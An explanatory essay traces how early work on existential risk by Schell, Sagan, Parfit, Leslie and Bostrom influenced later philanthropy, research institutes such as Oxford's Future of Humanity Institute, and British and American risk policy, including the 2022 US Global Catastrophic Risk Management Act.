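# How early theoretical work on existential risk influenced later research and policy

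## The early papers on existential risk and how to trace their influence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Nuclear war is the most familiar possible cause; engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence are newer ones. Between 1982 and 2013, a journalist, an astronomer and a few philosophers tried to work out why the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths it involves, what could bring it about, and how to rank it against other disasters. Parts of their work later appeared in philanthropy, government risk planning, AI research and law. It is hard to establish how much of this later activity would have happened if they had written nothing.

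### The founding texts

Writers imagined human extinction long before anyone studied it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, starts with Romantic literature such as Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) and moves on to the scientists who warned in the 1950s that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the early 1980s several people began to ask more precisely what such a war would destroy.

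In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), first published as a series of *New Yorker* articles that year, Jonathan Schell asked readers to picture two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people but leaves a few million on a habitable planet, which their descendants may one day fill again. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm. Nobody dies early, but within a lifetime or so no people are left. Schell called the death of the species a "second death", separate from the deaths of individuals, and feared that people stunned by billions of individual deaths would fail to notice it.

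Schell reasoned that the stake in extinction is infinite and that any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so people must treat a merely possible extinction as if it were certain. This works as a call to disarm, but it doesn't help in choosing between two policies that would each leave some risk, because by this reasoning a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as a one-in-two chance.

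Carl Sagan, the astronomer, gave a finite estimate of the loss from extinction, which Schell had treated as infinite. His article *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) was about nuclear winter, the possibility that a nuclear war would wreck the climate. Sagan counted future people as well as the dead. He assumed that the population stays level, people live about 100 years, and humanity lasts ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. On these assumptions, some 500 trillion people are still to come, and extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions, rather than the roughly ten times worse given by counting only the dead. His estimate is crude, but it allows comparison. Sagan also warned in the article that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims do.

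At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so if the last one percent die, nearly all of human history may never happen. His argument doesn't rely on an estimate of the number of future people. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes the passage at length. The comparison assumes that the surviving one percent would recover. If they never did, the two wars would be much more alike, and this is roughly the case that Bostrom's later work addresses.

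Earlier work was mostly about nuclear weapons. John Leslie, another philosopher, broadened the subject in *The End of the World* (1996), which surveys many threats together, discusses the ethics of extinction, and defends the doomsday argument. In this argument, a person treats herself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. She is more likely to find herself this early in the sequence if not very many people come after her, so extinction may be closer than one would estimate from the separate threats alone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that it was a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual situation. He still called Leslie's book excellent and drew facts from it.

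Nick Bostrom named the category in a 2002 paper. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. His notice of that draft referred to "what I call 'existential risks'", which suggests the term was new. The published paper added a definition and a catalogue of more than twenty scenarios. Bostrom complained in it that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Parts of the paper now look dated. Its list of sudden extinctions puts malicious use of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, fourth, just behind the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

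*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, also covered disasters that humanity would survive. In his 2013 paper in *Global Policy*, Bostrom revised the definition and classification of existential risks and presented both alongside the argument that future lives are so numerous that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs most ordinary good deeds.

### Extinction and lost potential

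In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The wider category of global catastrophic risk includes any risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover.

Schell's two catastrophes show that a death toll cannot determine whether a disaster is existential. The war with a few million survivors is a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuild. The sterilising substance kills no one, but it is existential because it leads to extinction.

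Bostrom uses a different example for lost potential. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, he wrote, but humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to make its overthrow impossible, and then stopped all further progress, would be an existential disaster because it would be permanent, even if everybody under it lived to old age.

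The disputes are about this second half. "Potential" needs a standard, and Bostrom's was ambitious. In 2002 he measured it by "posthumanity", a society of people whom technology has given far greater capacities and much longer lives. By 2013 he had switched to "technological maturity", which is close to the most productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. He used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species, so humanity would not count as extinct if our descendants altered themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and permanently preventing such change might itself be a catastrophe. Beard and Torres describe this first phase of the field as explicitly transhumanist, meaning that it wanted technology to carry people past their biological limits. Many people who dread extinction don't share that hope. They can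 accept the first half of the definition and reject the second, or keep the word "potential" and mean something else by it.

Bostrom conceded in 2013 that the concept is partly evaluative, because calling a future dismally flawed requires a view of what a good one would contain. Limiting the definition to extinction would avoid this problem, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who reviews the available options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that such a definition is useful but does not cover all the cases of interest.

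Bostrom placed existential risks within a larger scheme. Each risk has a scope, meaning how many people it threatens, and an intensity (he later wrote "severity"), meaning how badly it would hit each of them. The 2002 version has six cells, with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
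| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom left a third dimension, probability, off the chart. By this he meant probability as judged on the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody was sure yet, so Bostrom counted it as a real risk at the time.

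Later versions of the grid added categories. The version in the 2008 volume, reproduced in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), includes "transgenerational" scope, which covers everyone who could come to exist as well as everyone alive. In 2013 Bostrom used five grades of scope, up to "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations), and three of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. The change brings the grid into line with Parfit, since it now shows that the main loss lies in the future.

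Nick Bostrom also classified existential disasters by how they happen, first in 2002 and again in 2013. The 2002 names come partly from T. S. Eliot. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", human life goes on but never reaches the posthuman stage. In "shrieks", it reaches only a very narrow and poor version of that stage. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what made it valuable. The 2013 classes are human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination.

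*Calamity Theory*, a critical book on this literature, criticizes the grid. Its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* argues that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high and so relegates planet-wide historical violence to a lesser category. Bostrom had partly answered this in advance by writing that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that a global disaster that humanity survives can still be terminal for a persecuted people. But he also called the worst catastrophes of history "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, so the ranking is present in his own work, and anyone who uses the grid to set priorities adopts that ranking too.

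### What counts as influence

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that support for work on existential risk "could not build" until the conceptual foundations were in place. If he was right, much of what came later could not have happened without those concepts. The evidence for testing this claim varies in strength.

A mention is the weakest evidence of influence. If a minister or company executive names Bostrom or uses the words "existential risk", that proves little more than that the speaker or speechwriter had come across the name or phrase. People also describe threats to a political party or a currency as existential, with no thought of extinction.

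A citation is stronger evidence of influence because it ties a particular document to a particular claim, and a reader can check whether the document supports the claim. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites a specific page of Leslie's book for the size of the world's plutonium stock and a chapter for the ethics of extinction, so he had evidently used the book. Many citations are less specific, and some authors add them after finishing the argument.

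Adopted wording is even stronger evidence of influence. When officials define their subject with Bostrom's two-part formula, or a researcher divides scenarios by his classes, the concept has shaped what they wrote. The wording can also show which paper they drew on, since "shrieks" points to the 2002 paper and "flawed realization" to the 2013 one. But writers can also pick up wording secondhand. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast summary from Hear This Idea, quotes the 2002 definition exactly but dates it to 2003. If the same error appeared in other texts, it would suggest that the writers had copied from one another rather than from the paper.

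The strongest evidence of influence is a changed decision to fund, forbid, build or abandon something, with a record of both what the decision-makers had intended before and how the idea helped change their minds. This is stronger evidence than adopted wording because an agency can easily apply new vocabulary to a programme it had already settled on. But civil servants seldom cite their sources, so a decision may owe a great deal to a paper that nobody cites. The best evidence is then testimony from the people involved, who may have their own reasons to credit one source over another.

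For each case of supposed influence, we need to ask what the author claimed, who carried the claim to the people who acted on it, what changed, and what would have happened without the work.

Schell's articles are a good test case for tracing influence. He claimed that extinction is a separate loss and that no one has the right to gamble with it. The *New Yorker* brought the claim to the public, and the book followed within months. In *The End of the Future* (1982), the philosopher Jeff McMahan reported that the American campaign against the arms race had drawn considerable inspiration from the articles. His contemporary account is evidence that they influenced a movement, but not that they influenced any government's decision. McMahan also gave most of the credit for rousing Americans to the Reagan administration and its belligerent posturing. There would probably have been a large anti-nuclear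 campaign in 1982 without Schell, though one with less to say about future generations.

The episode also counts against the broadest reading of Bostrom's claim, because people mobilised against one extinction threat twenty years before the general term existed. The term may have made it possible to build support for work on existential risks as a whole, including risks that no one was protesting.

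### Independent discovery

The last of the four questions is the hardest, because several people can have the same idea independently. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick judged in 1874 that failing to prevent human extinction would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, as Hear This Idea recounts, and the astronomer Ernst Öpik wrote in 1973 of the thousands of future generations who would never see daylight. Schell, Sagan and Parfit followed in three consecutive years. They may have read one another, but the arms race they were all living through would have been enough to prompt the thought in each of them separately.

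Bostrom's 2002 paper poses a similar puzzle. Its reference list has more than a hundred entries but includes none of those three. He may have arrived at the point alone, met it in Leslie, or picked it up from conversation; we can't tell which from a missing citation. When he quoted Parfit's comparison in 2013, he used it to support a position he had held for over a decade. Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest, who have reappraised Schell's work, argue more broadly that recent writers on planetary politics tend to play down how much their work owes to the nuclear age.

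Claims of independence also need checking. Sagan's group and another American team presented their findings on the effects of nuclear war at a conference where, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, Soviet scientists said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. That may well be true, but scientists on either side of the Cold War would have liked to be able to say so.

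Schell observed that scientists often make the same discovery separately because anyone can inspect nature, while no two poets have ever independently written the same poem. The concept of existential risk is partly like a discovery and partly like a poem. Anyone who multiplies people by generations will find that extinction is a special kind of loss, and several people did. The pairing of extinction with lost potential looks more like the work of one author, Bostrom, who noted in 2013 that most discussion until then had dealt with extinction alone. He also had forerunners, and cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* for its picture of a world permanently frozen by its own government. But a later text that treats permanent stagnation and extinction as a single category is better evidence of his influence than one that only discusses the end of the world.

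Shared causes also make influence hard to trace. Bostrom's explanation for the field's late start includes factors other than the power of concepts: the relevant science was new, most of the big risks still lay ahead, and the public was becoming more aware of global threats. Any of these could have led a government to act even if no philosopher had written a paper. Economists also had their own reason to consider extinction risk. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year, about 9.5 percent over a century, to help decide how much weight to give the future.

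The question of whether later work would have happened without an early paper seldom has a yes or no answer. If others were close to the same idea, an author's influence depends on how much sooner the idea arrived and in what form. A few years' head start may matter little in a debate that runs for decades, but it can matter a good deal if someone founds an institution or writes a law during those years, because people tend to keep the definitions they began with.

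## Future lives, philanthropic money and the first research institutes

Parfit and Sagan explained why human extinction would be so great a loss, but neither told donors what to do about it. Bostrom (2003) did so in *Astronomical Waste*, though the first half of the seven-page *Utilitas* paper reads instead like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

### Speed and safety in "Astronomical Waste"

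Bostrom begins with the stars that are burning now with nobody around to use their energy. If humanity will one day settle other star systems and fill them with people whose lives are worth living, then every year of delay is a year of such lives lost. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, on the assumption that future people could live as computer simulations:

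- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

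Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans, because many people doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. He says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

So far, this is an argument for settling the stars quickly, since doing so even one second sooner would create more lives than any charity has ever saved. But Bostrom points out that humanity might never settle them. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people's actions today could speed up or delay settlement by years or decades at most. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

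To see where this figure comes from, suppose the settled future would last a billion years, with the same number of lives in each year. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is worth one percent of a billion years, or ten million years. A delay of ten million years would only remove that many years from the start. Since the future could last several billion years, the true figure would be higher.

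The number of lives per second doesn't affect this result, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. A reader who finds 10²⁹ absurd can substitute ten trillion, or even ten, and safety still outweighs speed by the same ratio. The size of the future population matters only when reducing existential risk is compared with something outside the calculation, such as preventing malaria. Donors have to make that comparison, and the argument is much easier to challenge there.

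Bostrom addressed his conclusion to utilitarians, who in his view could replace "maximize expected aggregate utility" with "minimize existential risk". He thought it also held for anyone who adds up welfare across people and doesn't discount future welfare. The conclusion changes for people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on the scale of world poverty but not one that outweighs everything else. If they also think there is at least a one percent chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the settled future, they have a strong reason to prevent extinction but also a reason to hurry, because people are dying of old age in the meantime.

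Readers soon simplified Bostrom's argument. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, took Bostrom's paper as advice that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. That leaves out the half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk that concerns lost potential. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers also mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom used it for the loss from expanding late.

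### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised calculations of this kind in several papers, including *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). He is willing to grant that future people matter as much as present ones, but he argues that the calculations leave things out.

One omission is how long the reduction in risk must last. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years only if it makes humanity one point more likely to last the whole billion years, not just this century. A billion years is ten million centuries, and even a one percent chance of surviving that long would require an average risk below about one in two million per century. The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, puts the risk for this century at one in six.

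Thorstad makes the point with a simple model. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century and each century humanity survives is worth *v*. Getting through the present century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all those expected to follow. If we cut the risk by a fraction *f* in this century only, the chance of getting through rises by *f* × *r*. Multiplying this by *v*/*r* gives an expected gain of *f* × *v*. The gain doesn't depend on *r*, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future we can expect. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of one century of human life.

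The same model also weakens Bostrom's case for safety over speed. If the risk is a constant 1 percent per century, eliminating it for this century is worth a delay of only about a hundred years. If the risk is a constant 20 percent, reducing it by one percentage point this century is worth a delay of five or six years.

Thorstad also objects to the assumption that every star system would be filled with as many people as it could support. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, and people may choose to have far fewer children than their resources would allow.

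The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Parfit and Ord both thought humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could be much safer afterwards, for instance once it has spread to other planets. Bostrom's calculation makes a similar assumption. He treats whether settlement happens at all as the main uncertainty, then assumes the settled future lasts as long as the galaxies do. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, surviving the present century would be worth about a million centuries. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far, soon, and stay low, and he finds the reasons for expecting this weak. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but might not protect it from a hostile AI that could follow people there.

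Defenders can reply that the risk might still fall that far. If there is only a one percent chance of this, surviving this century is still worth about ten thousand centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a hundred. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the value comes from a scenario that the person doing the calculation considers very unlikely, and no one can check whether the right figure is one percent or a hundredth of that.

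### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky, the donor whose decisions are best documented, distrusted this kind of reasoning long before Thorstad wrote about it. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, and he later ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 he summarized how his views had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave a much longer personal account in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, published by Open Philanthropy.

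In the longer account, Karnofsky recalls that people he met from 2007 onwards, among them Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, pointed him to "Astronomical Waste". They belonged to a circle that later became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He found the group interesting but wasn't persuaded. He was bothered by very unusual conclusions drawn from simple logic with little investigation, and he cites Bostrom's paper as a good example. When he tried such arguments on friends, they felt that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He also took "existential risk" to mean extinction, and says he didn't have the wider definition in mind at the time.

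He was even less impressed by the case for giving to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group around Eliezer Yudkowsky that worked on making advanced AI safe. Most supporters he met argued that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. The group itself rejected this reasoning, which it had named "Pascal's Mugging" after an imaginary mugger who gets your wallet by promising an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out.

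Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because of the reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed it before publication, thought its message much like MIRI's, though more carefully put, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead the book drew praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky didn't find the criticisms strong. He had assumed that experts had good reasons for their silence, but after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, he concluded that most of them had not thought about the problem. He had also learned more about machine learning, and had found that the leading people at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute expected to be able to argue for probabilities of at least one or ten percent, rather than relying on infinitesimal chances.

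Karnofsky's change of mind is the strongest kind of evidence, because it changed a decision and his earlier views are on record. He says that his move from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's taking on this work. But it is much stronger evidence for the influence of *Superintelligence* and the people around Bostrom than for that of the 2003 argument, which Karnofsky had known for years without acting on it. Excitement about deep learning was also growing by 2015, so he might well have changed his mind without the book, though probably later.

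Open Philanthropy gave the 2003 paper more credit in testimony for *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a 2021 University of Oxford case study of the effects of Bostrom's research. The university reports the funder as saying that his work on astronomical waste was an important factor in its early engagement with arguments about the long-run future, an area that by then received half its funding. The university also puts Open Philanthropy's commitments on risks from advanced AI since 2015 at 114.8 million dollars. British universities submit such case studies to a national assessment that affects their funding, so they have a strong incentive to present the influence as large. The testimony came in an email from one programme officer, and the university mostly paraphrases it. Still, it doesn't contradict Karnofsky, who says that Bostrom's argument was one reason he found its advocates interesting,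 but that it took other things to persuade him.

The sums have grown enormously since then. In 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) described 2016 as its first year of giving at a high level, with over 100 million dollars across all the areas it had chosen for itself. It now operates as Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for its commitments:

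| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed 352 million dollars to the AI work, about three times the total Oxford reported for the years up to 2020, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same categories. Its largest AI safety grant so far is 160 million dollars for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder justifies the increase by how soon very powerful AI may arrive and by the need to prepare for other donors' money, not by the number of future lives. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, spending money to prevent it can be justified without counting trillions of future people.

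### Who paid for the institutes

Open Philanthropy was a late funder of Bostrom's own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future. Martin had given the university more than £70 million, then its largest gift, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, repeats a story that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner and that Martin was "blown away", but warns that the story is second-hand and that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. Martin already believed that humanity faced a make-or-break century, and there is no sign that he needed "Astronomical Waste" to convince him.

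His money also paid for little work on existential risk at first. The European Union funded the institute's first big project, on the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) that the staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. His report lists the main sources of money, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives the date of the European grant.

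| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The school's future technology programme | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million |
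| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Amlin paid for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together, which was useful but only loosely connected to human extinction. The 2018 grant was about three times the total that Martin's school, Amlin and private donors gave in the institute's first decade. So Bostrom and his colleagues wrote most of the founding work, including *Superintelligence*, with fairly little money before the field's big funder arrived, and the large grants paid for expansion.

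The Oxford institute also helped to start others. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who provided early funding, launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been Bostrom's administrator, and Sandberg credits him with turning the plan into a working centre. In 2014 Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. It organised the Puerto Rico conference and ran a round of research grants with ten million dollars from Elon Musk and a contribution from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether, gave the institute tokens worth several hundred million dollars.

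A few rich individuals paid for much of the field, and several of them had made their money in software or cryptocurrency. They were used to backing unlikely projects with very large possible payoffs, which may be one reason they listened when ordinary academic funders did not.

### The FTX Future Fund and the closure at Oxford

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the richest people in effective altruism, launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to give away at least 100 million dollars in the first year and perhaps as much as a billion, and it looked as if money would stop being a problem. The fund's head, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute and then at Open Philanthropy, so the institute's ideas could reach the fund directly through him. In *Looking Back at the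 Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes a summer when half the people in the institute's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who held back.

FTX went bankrupt that November, after Bankman-Fried had secretly used its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned, grantees lost money they had been counting on, and some who had already been paid later faced demands to return the money. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The fund was a very direct use of the argument that the long-term future should come first, but it was financed with money that did not belong to him.

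At Oxford, the institute was now held back by university restrictions rather than a lack of money. It had grown to about 40 staff before the pandemic, but in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its hiring and fundraising. Sandberg says this left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent. A donor offered to fund an expansion of the institute's project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, but it didn't happen because the staff found it too hard to get the university to accept the grant. The governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

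People who were there disagree about who was to blame for the institute's closure. Sandberg writes that faculty bureaucracy gradually suffocated it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the institute had badly hurt itself by being uncooperative, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough reports Bostrom's account that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email played no part in the decision.

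## Existential risk in national and United Nations risk planning

The phrase "existential risk" had been part of American federal law for sixteen months when Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024. This was roughly what the institute had hoped for. Sandberg describes its method as finding neglected topics, showing that people could make progress on them, and handing them on. Officials in London, Washington and the United Nations already had their own ways of planning for disasters. They adopted the vocabulary of existential risk quite readily, but only the Americans wrote it into a legal duty.

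### The 2014 chapter for the British government

Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, devoted his 2014 annual report to innovation and risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the report's evidence volume, defines existential risk to include both "the premature extinction of humanity" and the lasting loss of its potential. The wording is very close to Bostrom's of 2013, but it refers to "humanity", which civil servants probably found easier to accept than Bostrom's reference to Earth-originating intelligent life.

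Beckstead and Ord used a calculation to explain why governments should worry more about technology than about nature. Humans have existed for some 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. They did the same for *Homo erectus*, which survived about 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They reported a result below 2 percent; it is nearer 3 percent, but this makes little difference to the argument. Powerful technology has no such reassuring record. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for less than a century, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even".

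Nobody could do this calculation in a world where humans had already died out, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. This objection applies less to the chapter's figure for mammals in general, whose species typically last about 2.2 million years.

They also explained why governments would tend to neglect the problem. Every country benefits when one of them reduces the risk, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The costs of regulation fall on particular industries, while many of the people who benefit haven't been born. And a government can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives. In the policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues (2014) added that warning times can be short, noting that only six years separated Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt from the bombing of Hiroshima.

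Beckstead and Ord asked only that officials include existential risks in horizon scanning, foresight programmes, risk assessments and research. On AI, they compared a survey answered by 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers with the views of a 2009 panel of leading researchers, who doubted that radical change would happen. They had limited confidence in both sources, but thought the disagreement was enough reason for the government to monitor AI.

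The Government Office for Science printed the chapter with a notice that the volume did not represent any government's policy. So the concept had appeared in an official publication, but no minister had endorsed it and no department had to act on it.

### Future generations in Parliament

In 2018 Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student attached to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, co-wrote a paper recommending an all-party parliamentary group for future generations in Britain. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers, with no power to make law. *Existential Risk*, an account of the centre's influence that the University of Cambridge submitted to the national research assessment, says that the centre's researchers then created the group with sympathetic politicians and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group held five events on technological risks and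 in 2019 opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy.

Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, became the group's co-chair in February 2019. The following month he visited the Cambridge researchers to discuss a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and they advised on the draft. According to the university, he confirmed that neither the campaign nor the bill would exist without the centre's work. The group's coordinator said that the group would not exist without it either.

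The claim about the group is credible because the people who proposed it also set it up. I doubt part of the claim about the bill, since Bird modelled it on Wales's 2015 future generations act, in which Cambridge had no part. The researchers may well have determined when he started and added technological risks to his list of concerns. The bill did not become law, so even on the university's account, the work produced only the group and a draft bill.

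After the pandemic began, the argument in Britain moved from future generations to resilience, a country's ability to withstand shocks of any kind. *Future Proof* (2021), which Ord co-wrote for a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, urged the government to appoint a chief risk officer. A House of Lords committee on extreme risks asked for the same post that December. The government instead announced a head of resilience, a new post covering emergencies in general, in its 2022 resilience framework. The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's risk assessment, likewise sets out scenarios that emergency planners might face within a few years. This short horizon suits floods and power cuts better than a small risk that builds up over a century or a disaster that would leave no one to respond.

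### The American law

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) gave the reasons for the bill in two paragraphs of its report on the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. It relied on the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, and on *Global Trends 2040*, a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the heads of American intelligence. The two paragraphs cite no philosopher. The council had published such forecasts since the late 1990s, but had not discussed existential risk in them before 2021.

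Parts of the bill disappeared on the way to enactment. In October, as the *Congressional Record* (2022) shows, its supporters tried to attach a version to the annual defence bill, and that was how it became law on 23 December. A member of Congress who wanted to fund the armed forces could therefore vote for it without having any opinion about human extinction. The bill that the Senate committee approved differs in several ways from the text in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title:

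| | Committee's bill | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A new interagency committee set up by the President | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| Director of National Intelligence | A member of the committee | Not among the officials named |
| Plans to keep the government running | A separate report on whether they are adequate | No such report |
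| Strategy for helping civilians | Open to the public, with a classified annex if needed | No rule about publication |

Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". In the same title of the U.S. Code, it defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". These definitions leave out Bostrom's concern with lost potential. A permanent world dictatorship might still count as a global catastrophe under this wording, but so would a terrible war from which humanity recovers in fifty years, and Bostrom wanted to separate the two. However, officials who use the narrow definition don't have to decide what humanity's potential is.

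The law created two main duties, the first of which was to assess the risks. The Secretary had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years, with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and an analysis of the most worrying threats. Congress named severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies.

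The second duty was to write a strategy for meeting the basic needs of American civilians after a catastrophe and add it to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans. The planners must assume that much of the infrastructure is down, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy fighting to help. These assumptions are bleak by the standards of disaster relief, but the strategy is still for disasters that Americans survive. It has almost nothing to do with extinction, which Congress defined separately.

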